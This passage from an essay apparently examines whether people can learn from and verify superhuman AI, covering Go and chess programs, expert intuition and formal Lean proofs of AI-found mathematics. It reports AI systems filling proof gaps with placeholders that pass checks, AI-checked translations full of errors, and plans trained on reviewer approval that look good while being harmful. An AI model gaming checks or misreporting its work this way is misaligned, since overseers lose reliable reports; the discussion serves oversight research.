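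Classroom results are less clear. When Kaplan and Du tried to reproduce the laboratory findings with statistics students, changing the format of the question made no difference, though they did report effects of training students to represent the problem. If that pattern holds more widely, students may gain more from learning to work out the counts themselves than from being given them.

### Three doors

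The Monty Hall problem shows how wrong a correct answer can seem. A contestant in a game show picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers her the chance to switch to the remaining door. The problem is to decide whether she should switch.

Switching doubles her chance of winning, although it seems pointless because the two remaining doors look equally likely to hide the car. Her first choice is right one time in three, and switching loses only in those games. In the other two thirds, the host has to avoid opening the door with the car, so the car is behind the other door he leaves closed.

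We can make the reason clearer by counting 300 games and comparing this host with a forgetful one, who opens either of the other doors at random:

| Where the car is | Host who knows | Forgetful host |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the door she picked | 100 games | 100 games |
| Behind the door the host opens | 0 games | 100 games |
| Behind the last door | 200 games | 100 games |

If the host knows where the car is, switching wins 200 of 300 games and staying wins the other 100. A forgetful host reveals the car in 100 of the games. In the 200 where he happens to reveal a goat, staying and switching each win 100, so people who insist on even chances would be right if the host were forgetful. The contestant sees an open door and a goat in both cases, but the right answer depends on how the host chose the door.

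*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews research published since 2000. It finds possible causes of error at every stage of the problem, any one of which would be enough to mislead people. It also treats making the better choice and understanding the probabilities as separate achievements. A person can learn to switch without knowing why switching works, and feedback and explanation contribute to the two achievements in different ways.

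Someone who learns only by playing gets noisy feedback, because staying wins a third of the time. If she stays in her first three games, her chance of winning at least once is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so her early experience may well reassure her that staying works. After a few hundred games, the difference should be obvious to anyone keeping score. She might then switch every time, and even come to feel that switching is right, without knowing why.

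A player who had learned to switch purely from results would be in trouble if the rules changed. Suppose a new host opens a door and offers a switch only when the contestant has picked the car. Switching now always loses, but she would keep switching until she had lost often enough to learn to stop. A player who understood why switching worked under the old rules could work out the answer before the first game. But she might have to remind herself of the reasoning each time, because two closed doors would still look like an even chance.

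Animals provide the clearest evidence of what feedback can teach without explanation. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that pigeons learned to sort images of human tissue into benign and malignant. They could classify images they had never seen, and they performed as well as experienced pathologists. So reliable intuition about an unfamiliar kind of pattern doesn't require understanding it. But the pigeons could not say what they were responding to, and a person who had the same skill and understood no more than they did could not tell when that skill was about to fail.

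### A maze in four dimensions

Our ancestors met small samples, uncertain signs and broken promises, so a sceptic could say that all this training only improved abilities people already had. Four-dimensional space is a better test because our ancestors never encountered it. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* describes an experiment, published by T. N. Aflalo and M. S. A. Graziano in 2008, in which five adults learned to find their way around a four-dimensional maze.

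The participants saw the maze as a flat picture on a screen. The colour ranged from red to blue and showed their position along the fourth dimension, with the two ends labelled "hot" and "cold". When they reached the end of the maze, they had to point back to where they had started. They practised at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks, and learned after each attempt how far off they had been.

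For example, suppose someone goes three steps east, two north, one up and four towards "hot". To point back to the start, she must combine three steps west, two south, one down and four towards "cold". If she got the first three right but forgot the fourth dimension, she would point about 47 degrees away from the start.

In the laboratory, participants improved quickly over about the first 20 attempts and then stopped improving. After about 160 attempts they began to improve again. They also did better than simulated players that used only three-dimensional reasoning, which suggests that they had learned to take the fourth dimension into account. The late improvement may mean that practice had changed how they did it.

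The experiment doesn't establish that the participants could picture four-dimensional space. They could have done the task by keeping a rough tally of their movement towards "hot" or "cold" and combining it with an ordinary sense of direction. Only five people took part, and they learned one task with weeks of help. Pointing home in a maze is much simpler than judging an argument about four-dimensional shapes. Still, they got better at a spatial task that evolution cannot have prepared them for, which counts against the idea that ancestral experience sets a fixed limit on what people can learn to do.

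### When practice produces good intuition

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain patterns worth learning, and the expert must have had prompt feedback that reliably showed whether their judgements were right. The maze met both conditions, because its geometry never changed and the participants learned their error after every attempt.

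Many professions don't meet these conditions. Morewedge and colleagues note that training works well in weather forecasting, firefighting and chess, where experts learn to recognise a pattern and respond to it. But in parole decisions, staff assessment and clinical psychological testing, even highly trained professionals are less accurate than very simple mathematical models. The reasons are easy to see in hiring, where a manager may wait years to find out whether she chose well and never finds out how the people she turned down would have done. She can become more confident with experience without getting better at judging candidates.

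People also tend to have good intuition only about the kinds of problems on which they have had feedback. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, yet forecasters are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Physicists who can estimate the answer to a quantum mechanics problem before calculating it have had years of practice on similar problems with known answers. We should not expect that practice to make them good judges of a new kind of argument in biology.

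People can therefore develop intuition about a new pattern of reasoning, but they need many examples that are similar in the right way, and a prompt and reliable verdict on each. An engineer who meets an unfamiliar pattern in a sixty-page argument about a power grid has only one example. If she accepts the argument and it is wrong, she may not find out until the grid fails. If the grid never fails, she won't know whether the argument was sound or she was lucky.

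### Who marks the answers

All this training depended on someone or something that already had the right answers. When people asked Lehman and colleagues how they knew their preferred answers were correct, they replied that testers generally count an answer as right when experts agree on it, and that the experts they had consulted overwhelmingly agreed with theirs. In the maze, a computer could calculate the direction of the start. The pigeons' trainers had to know which images showed cancer. If no expert can judge an argument, a teacher can't establish the right answer by asking experts.

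A mistaken teacher may also train people as effectively as a good one. If a computer version of the three-door game secretly used the host who offers a switch only when the player has picked the car, players would learn to stay, and with enough practice staying would probably come to feel right. Similarly, if an AI system taught the engineer a faulty pattern and then marked her exercises by that pattern, her marks would improve even though her judgement was getting worse.

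To guard against this, she needs exercises whose answers she can check without relying on the system, and small versions of her problem might work. A control program with ten on/off settings has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. She could study the system's reasoning about hundreds of such programs, decide each time whether it was sound, and then find out whether the dangerous state could occur. Chess grandmasters who learn from a program can similarly test its ideas by playing games.

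Sixty settings have more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer checking a billion every second would take over 36 years to try them all. The engineer would have to hope that what she had learned from small programs also held for large ones. The business students faced the same difficulty when they moved from the game to the racing case, but their teachers knew the answer to the case.

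## What people have learned from superhuman Go and chess programs

Go and chess players already learn from programs that no person can match. The games have fixed rules and clear results, so players can try an idea and see whether it wins instead of taking it on trust. If people can learn unfamiliar reasoning from any superhuman system, they should be able to learn it from these programs.

The best programs are far stronger than the best human players. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to win a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their games. A player rated 3,900, 1,285 points below AlphaGo Zero, could expect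 to win about one game in 1,600.

### Move 37

In March 2016 an earlier program, AlphaGo, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo made this move on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn as children to make it only on the third or fourth.

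*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects the memories of two people who worked on AlphaGo about an unexpected move in its Seoul match. David Silver, who was there, recalls that Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague who knew Go well was explaining the moves. The colleague said he would not expect this one in a human game, and the group spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be". AlphaGo won, and experts wrote articles about the move. Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

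Something similar happened in chess in 1997, when Garry Kasparov lost a game to IBM's program Deep Blue. The quality of its play surprised him so much that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. In both cases, experts saw a strong move that didn't fit their idea of how a machine plays, and suspected human error or human help.

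*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This number only measures how unusual the move was, although people often quote it as if it measured brilliance. A terrible move would also have had a low estimate.

Experts may have come to understand move 37, or they may only have explained it in hindsight. Once a game is won, almost any odd move can look like part of a plan. The win is also weak evidence that this move was good, because AlphaGo was the stronger player and might have won with an ordinary one. Someone who understood the move could judge whether a fifth-line shoulder hit would work in a new position before seeing a program's answer. Silver's remark shows that players now accept the idea, but not that they can make this judgment.

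Players at least had something to build on. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to an improved AlphaGo and said computers had shown that "humans are completely wrong" about Go. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that he was too harsh. The program, which beat that version 89–11 a few months later, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself for 40 days. Silver says that it rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, and only later replaced some of them with its own.

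### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. For example, if the program's choice would give a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each human move.

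Scientific American reports that the quality of human Go play stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games at an earlier move. Shin and colleagues found that these new moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but became associated with better decisions afterwards. They conclude that superhuman programs "may have" encouraged players to explore, which may in turn have improved their play.

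Other changes in professional Go could also explain an improvement at about that time. But *Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that suggest the programs were responsible. In one, the quality of play began to improve after a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. The gain was over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two points in less than two years, with younger players improving much more than older ones. The other study compared Go players who had access to such a program with players who had none because they were serving in the South Korean army. Only the players with access improved significantly.

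### Whether players copied or understood

These studies make it likely that access to the programs improved play. They can't show what the players learned, because they also used a program to measure the quality of play. A player who memorised the openings that program rates highly would score well without understanding them.

There are signs that professionals are copying Go programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that their moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, when one became publicly available. This is compatible with the rise in new moves, since a move copied from a program can still be new to the historical record. If a hundred professionals all learned the same opening from the same program, their games would look original compared with those of 1990 but very similar to one another.

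Copying a program's moves works best in the opening, where the same positions come up repeatedly. By the middle of a game, the position is usually one that nobody has seen before. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) is useful evidence because it covers both the opening and the middle of professional games from 1980 to 2026.

The researchers measure how much separate fights on the board depend on each other. KataGo, a strong open-source program, predicts who will control each point. The researchers then repeatedly add a stone at random and record which groups of stones and contested areas have prospects that change together. These links form a network. The researchers call its largest eigenvalue *tension*, which is high when many parts of the board strongly affect one another. For example, if every link has strength 1, four groups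 linked in two separate pairs have a tension of 1, while four groups all linked to one another have a tension of 3.

Professionals have played with consistently more tension since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, and their games are now closer to those of the programs. They leave more fights unsettled at once, which would be hard to do from memory. But in balanced positions their error rate still rises through the later part of the middle game, while that of strong programs seems to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to play more complex positions but still have more trouble with them than machines do.

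This is some evidence that players learned more than which moves to copy, but the rise began around 2008, when the programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. Tension also isn't a measure of skill. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games because beginners get into messy local fights. A better test of understanding would teach players one of a machine's ideas and compare their play before and after, using positions they had never seen and no program to consult.

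### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, carried out such a test in chess. They started with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network converts a position into long lists of numbers, from which it suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead along possible sequences of play. The researchers looked for ideas in those numbers:

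1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search preferred with sequences that it had rejected.
3. They looked for a few of the network's numbers that, when suitably weighted and added up, gave a higher total along the preferred sequence than along the rejected ones. They called each such set of weights a concept.

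Suppose a network described a position with only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 7 on the preferred path and 5, 6 and 3 on the rejected one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 would distinguish the two paths, giving totals of 7 and 3. In the real network, the list the researchers relied on most had 16,384 numbers. The method favours concepts that use few of them by making the total size of the weights, ‖*v*‖₁, as small as possible while keeping *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step. Here *v* is the list of weights, *z*⁺ is the network's numbers along the preferred path, and *z*⁻ is its numbers along a rejected one.

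Many of these concepts were of no use to a student, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this early version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

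To check for novelty, they then fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games always reproduced it better than those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original concepts, about 17 would pass both filters.

The first filter removed any idea the researchers could not teach to a machine pupil, so the grandmasters never saw those ideas. Some were probably useless, such as a pattern that fitted only one position, but others may have been real knowledge that is hard to pass on. The experiment can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not what share of its knowledge they could learn.

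### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are among the strongest players in the world. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words and no name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give the scores without saying which player was which:

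| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance looks harmless but weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same trade would leave White losing. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster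 correctly explained why it was clever to provoke the pawn. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

Explaining one move and then finding others like it comes close to understanding. But the study was very small and had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers could have asked other grandmasters to study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same final test. They ran this kind of comparison for the machine pupil but not for the people. Without it, we can't rule out that the later puzzles happened to be easier, or that the players only learned from the first round to distrust natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they argue that players this strong already look for surprising ideas.

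The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. But if scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the variation between concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure luck, but it would be much less certain than the published standard error implies. Schut and colleagues themselves call the experiment a proof of concept.

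Some players also seem to have learned an idea without trusting it. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a mistake. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy game Diplomacy, describes a similar reluctance in *AI Finds A Way*. He suspects a program's risky opening would improve his average results, but he doesn't play it in full because it feels "uncomfortably committal".

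Such caution may be sensible. AlphaZero can handle complicated positions because it calculates so well. People get tired and have limited time, so grandmasters who are ahead often simplify the game to avoid mistakes. A plan that is right for AlphaZero may be wrong for a person who can't calculate the rest of it.

### How unfamiliar the ideas were

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts in this experiment as "alien, but learnable", and argues that people need new words for machines' ideas. "Alien" seems too strong, because chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces. Schut and colleagues say the grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined such ideas. But the researchers struggled to describe the concepts. They summed one up as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not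 help anybody find a move. The grandmasters apparently learned something from the examples that nobody had managed to put into words.

More recent work tries to put such concepts into words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model could teach a concept in conversation, giving examples and quizzing the learner to find gaps in their understanding. The final test would be to predict where the concept applies in positions the learner has not seen.

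Language models aren't yet reliable teachers of this kind, at least in chess. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored models' explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Leading models did surprisingly badly, often pointing out superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appeared after one move but not after its rival, which nearly tripled the average score. The method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. Since the scoring is automatic, it doesn't show whether people would learn from the explanations.

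Some correct moves may have no explanation short enough to teach. Computers have worked out the result of every possible position in chess endings with only a few pieces left. In some of these endings, the winning side has to play dozens of exact moves that strong players can't make sense of. These moves may follow a simple principle that nobody has found, or they may be right only because every alternative fails.

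### Blind spots

A program that beats every human opponent can still misjudge particular positions. Researchers have trained other programs to find and exploit serious blind spots in KataGo and similar superhuman Go programs, causing blunders that a decent amateur would avoid. People have learned to exploit the same blind spots and have beaten the programs without computer help, although they remain far weaker at Go in general. Schut and colleagues also cite evidence that small changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero.

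An unfamiliar starting position can expose a weakness in a strong chess program. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a neural network that plays chess without looking ahead and has a rating of 2750, about as high as a leading grandmaster's. Its strength falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order but the rules are almost the same. Much of its skill must therefore have depended on positions like those in its training.

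Playing strength is good evidence that a program's moves are usually right in ordinary games, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular judgement is right. The programs' blind spots also suggest that a weaker player can sometimes correct a stronger one. People found these weaknesses by deliberately searching for them, with help from other programs and with game results that showed when they had succeeded.

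### Without a scoreboard

Learning from a program hasn't enabled people to supervise it. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, which suggested that people and machines would do best together. Carter writes that by the time of AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing. The grandmasters in Schut's experiment may have learned several of AlphaZero's ideas, but they would still do better to accept its moves than to overrule them.

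Other fields can borrow parts of the experiment. Researchers could compare the options a medical system prefers with those it rejects, look for a pattern, teach it to doctors through examples and test them on new patients. Marking the test would be the difficult part. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute. If the medical system's strength were less well established, a low mark might mean either that the doctor had failed to learn or that the system was wrong.

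Professional Go players also had good conditions for developing reliable intuition, with fixed rules and quick feedback. Even so, their improvement took more than a year to level off after a strong program became free to use.

The engineer would have less evidence to judge by. If she learned from her AI system and relied on it to mark her answers, she could pick up its blind spots along with its skill.

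## Checking a proof that nobody fully understands

If the engineer can't rely on her AI system to evaluate its own arguments, she needs an independent check. Mathematics has the best one, a small program that can confirm every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it and however strange its ideas are. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs that passed this check before mathematicians had understood them.

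### Answers that a program can check quickly

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of finding an answer and checking one by how the work grows with the size of the problem. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that some fast method can solve. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a fast method can check.

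Suppose a haulier has 100 crates and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly ten tonnes. Anyone who finds such a set can list its crates, and checking the list takes at most 99 additions. Finding the set may be much harder. A computer that tried a billion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast for every list of weights.

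Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is correct, some hard NP problems can be solved faster than most experts had assumed, but P ≠ NP may still be true.

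Finding a proof is a problem of this kind. We can ask whether a statement has a formal proof within a given length, and the certificate is the proof itself. Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that if a machine could find such proofs quickly, it could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers. If no selection of crates weighs ten tonnes, the haulier has no list to show, and nobody knows whether short evidence always exists in such cases. The definition also requires a rule for telling right answers from wrong ones, which plans and research usually lack.

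### Whether plans and research are easier to judge than to produce

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than doing it. Leike's case for supervising AI relies on much the same principle. If Christiano is right, people could safely use the work of AI systems that are better at research than people are, including work on AI safety.

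Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano was answering, denies that people can rely on this. He argues that a powerful AI system's output takes effect in a world people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting a plan whether its consequences will be good. For example, a biologist can read every letter of a long, unfamiliar DNA sequence without knowing what it would do in a living cell. The system may also consider options nobody has foreseen.

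John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a counterexample from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program stops. His other example was a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window while warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and are satisfied. Wentworth argued that people often miss even a large defect when they have no reason to look for it. Christiano disputed how large this defect was, and Wentworth tested an air conditioner at home to find out, so even a household appliance took some effort to evaluate.

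The example about programs is less damaging than it looks because a careful customer can insist on a program that obviously stops, such as one that counts down from ten, instead of judging whatever she is given. The air conditioner example is more worrying because a buyer who has never wondered where the replacement air comes from doesn't know what to insist on.

Much of the disagreement is about how reliable checking has to be. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers catch 95% of the harmful ones. Missing five may be acceptable if the plans are for air conditioners, but one of them could be for the power grid. The reviewers will also do worse if the system was trained on which plans reviewers approved, because it may have learned to produce harmful plans that look good.

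Christiano's view is at its strongest in formal mathematics, where the rules for a valid step leave nothing to the reviewer's taste.

### Proofs too long for referees

Mathematicians turned to formal proof partly because some arguments had become too long for people to check. One was the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which had divided its audience in Berkeley. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof of the theorem in a language called Coq. One small program checked both the general argument and the calculations, which resolved the doubts on both sides.

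The Kepler conjecture of 1611 says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills π ÷ √18, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of text with very large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005.

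Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write the whole proof in a formal language. He and more than twenty colleagues finished it in 2014. Few mathematicians would spend eleven years confirming a result that most of their colleagues already believed, so for a long time only specialists wrote formal proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is now the most prominent of these languages in mathematics. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows what it does:

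1. The user gives a definition: a whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k*.
2. The user states the theorem: if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
3. The user, or a program working for her, supplies the proof. Since *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k* for some whole numbers *j* and *k*, their sum is 2(*j* + *k*), so *j* + *k* is the number that the definition requires.
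4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that *j* + *k* is a whole number and that the equation follows from the rules of arithmetic.

Ordinary programming languages do something similar when they sort expressions into types and reject certain combinations, such as adding a number to a name. In Lean, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check the proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

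An AI system can search for a proof by any means, including guesswork, because the kernel checks the result and rejects any invalid proof. A person who accepts the theorem therefore has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms, but not the AI system.

Users also have to check for gaps. In Lean code, the word "sorry" marks a skipped step. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, counts a proof as a solution only if it contains no "sorry" and uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. A single command lists the axioms a proof uses.

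None of this shows that the theorem means what people take it to mean. Suppose someone defining "even" carelessly allowed *k* to be a fraction. Then 5 would be even, because 5 = 2 × 5/2, and the kernel would accept a proof of this. Every step would be valid, but "even" would no longer have its usual meaning.

### Formal statements that say the wrong thing

Such mistakes also happen in serious work. A September 2026 review of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* found several. The definitions used to state the Hodge conjecture, which concerns certain geometric shapes, allowed only shapes with no points, so the conjecture held automatically, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns. In the statement of P versus NP, an error in how certificates were written down put every problem in NP, including problems no program can solve, which would have made P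 ≠ NP easy to prove.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a less obvious example. In simplified form, a text defines *n* as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, and then sets *r* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). No such *n* exists, because every whole number equals itself plus 0. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers gives 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts a correct proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, even though the *r* in the text doesn't exist.

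AI systems make such mistakes in large numbers. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta reported translating 56% of the statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined the translation of that book and said he could not find one statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

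In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to translate the disproof into Lean. In one, an automated system needed number theory that nobody had yet written in Lean, and it filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, the team completed its formal proof by listing the two deepest results as assumptions. This second proof is useful because anyone who reads the theorem can see what it assumes.

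People can test formal statements. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* asks anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that the new version isn't trivially true or false. A similar test of the careless definition of "even" would have checked whether 5 counted as even. But somebody has to think of trying 5, and a statement can pass every test people think of and still be wrong.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

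On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in the collection. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the main equation is

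∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*∆*u* + ∇*p* = *f*,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force. The theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1, while the fluid's energy stays below a fixed limit. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time.

Parts of the argument are easy to follow. We can choose any flow that doesn't compress the fluid and make the equation hold by defining *f* as the sum of the terms on the left side. Keeping *f* smooth is difficult because those terms grow without limit as the fluid speeds up, so they have to cancel very precisely.

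The flow in the paper is a shrinking vortex. When the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 10,000, the core's width and height each shrink by a factor of about 100, so its volume falls by a factor of about a million. Its speed rises by a factor of about 100. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the core's energy falls by a factor of about 100. The speed can therefore grow without limit without requiring unlimited energy. Most of the 166 pages deal with the corrections needed to make the cancellation work.

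OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working together, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) compares this with a 2005 estimate that a person needed 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. The factor of 20 is Cook's guess, and the 17 hours don't measure how much computing the model used, but formalising a long proof clearly takes far less time than it did.

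The Lean code passed the check, and few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

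Specialists have had the same experience with smaller results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI-written proof in his own area is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. He recognises that the proof starts where his own paper left off.

The Navier–Stokes proof also draws heavily on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy behind it. They had built flows from layers that were harmless individually but together reached unlimited speed. However, these flows needed a force that was not smooth. The paper may therefore be strange more for its length and presentation than for a new pattern of reasoning.

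Understanding may also come after a proof is found. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, verifying the argument and putting it into a form that other mathematicians could use.

A confident AI-written proof deserves less trust if it has no Lean version. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct, but experts had found an error in one it had been confident about. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers considered human referees essential in a later round because AI systems can take unconventional routes to a solution and can also invent answers.

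### A theorem and the paper beside it

Mathematicians trying to learn from OpenAI's paper need to know whether its argument is sound as well as whether its theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues showed in October 2026 why a Lean proof of the theorem may not establish that the paper's argument is sound.

They began with a school-level claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The claim is true, but they wrote a bad proof of it, factorising the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claiming neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1, while the product is −1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

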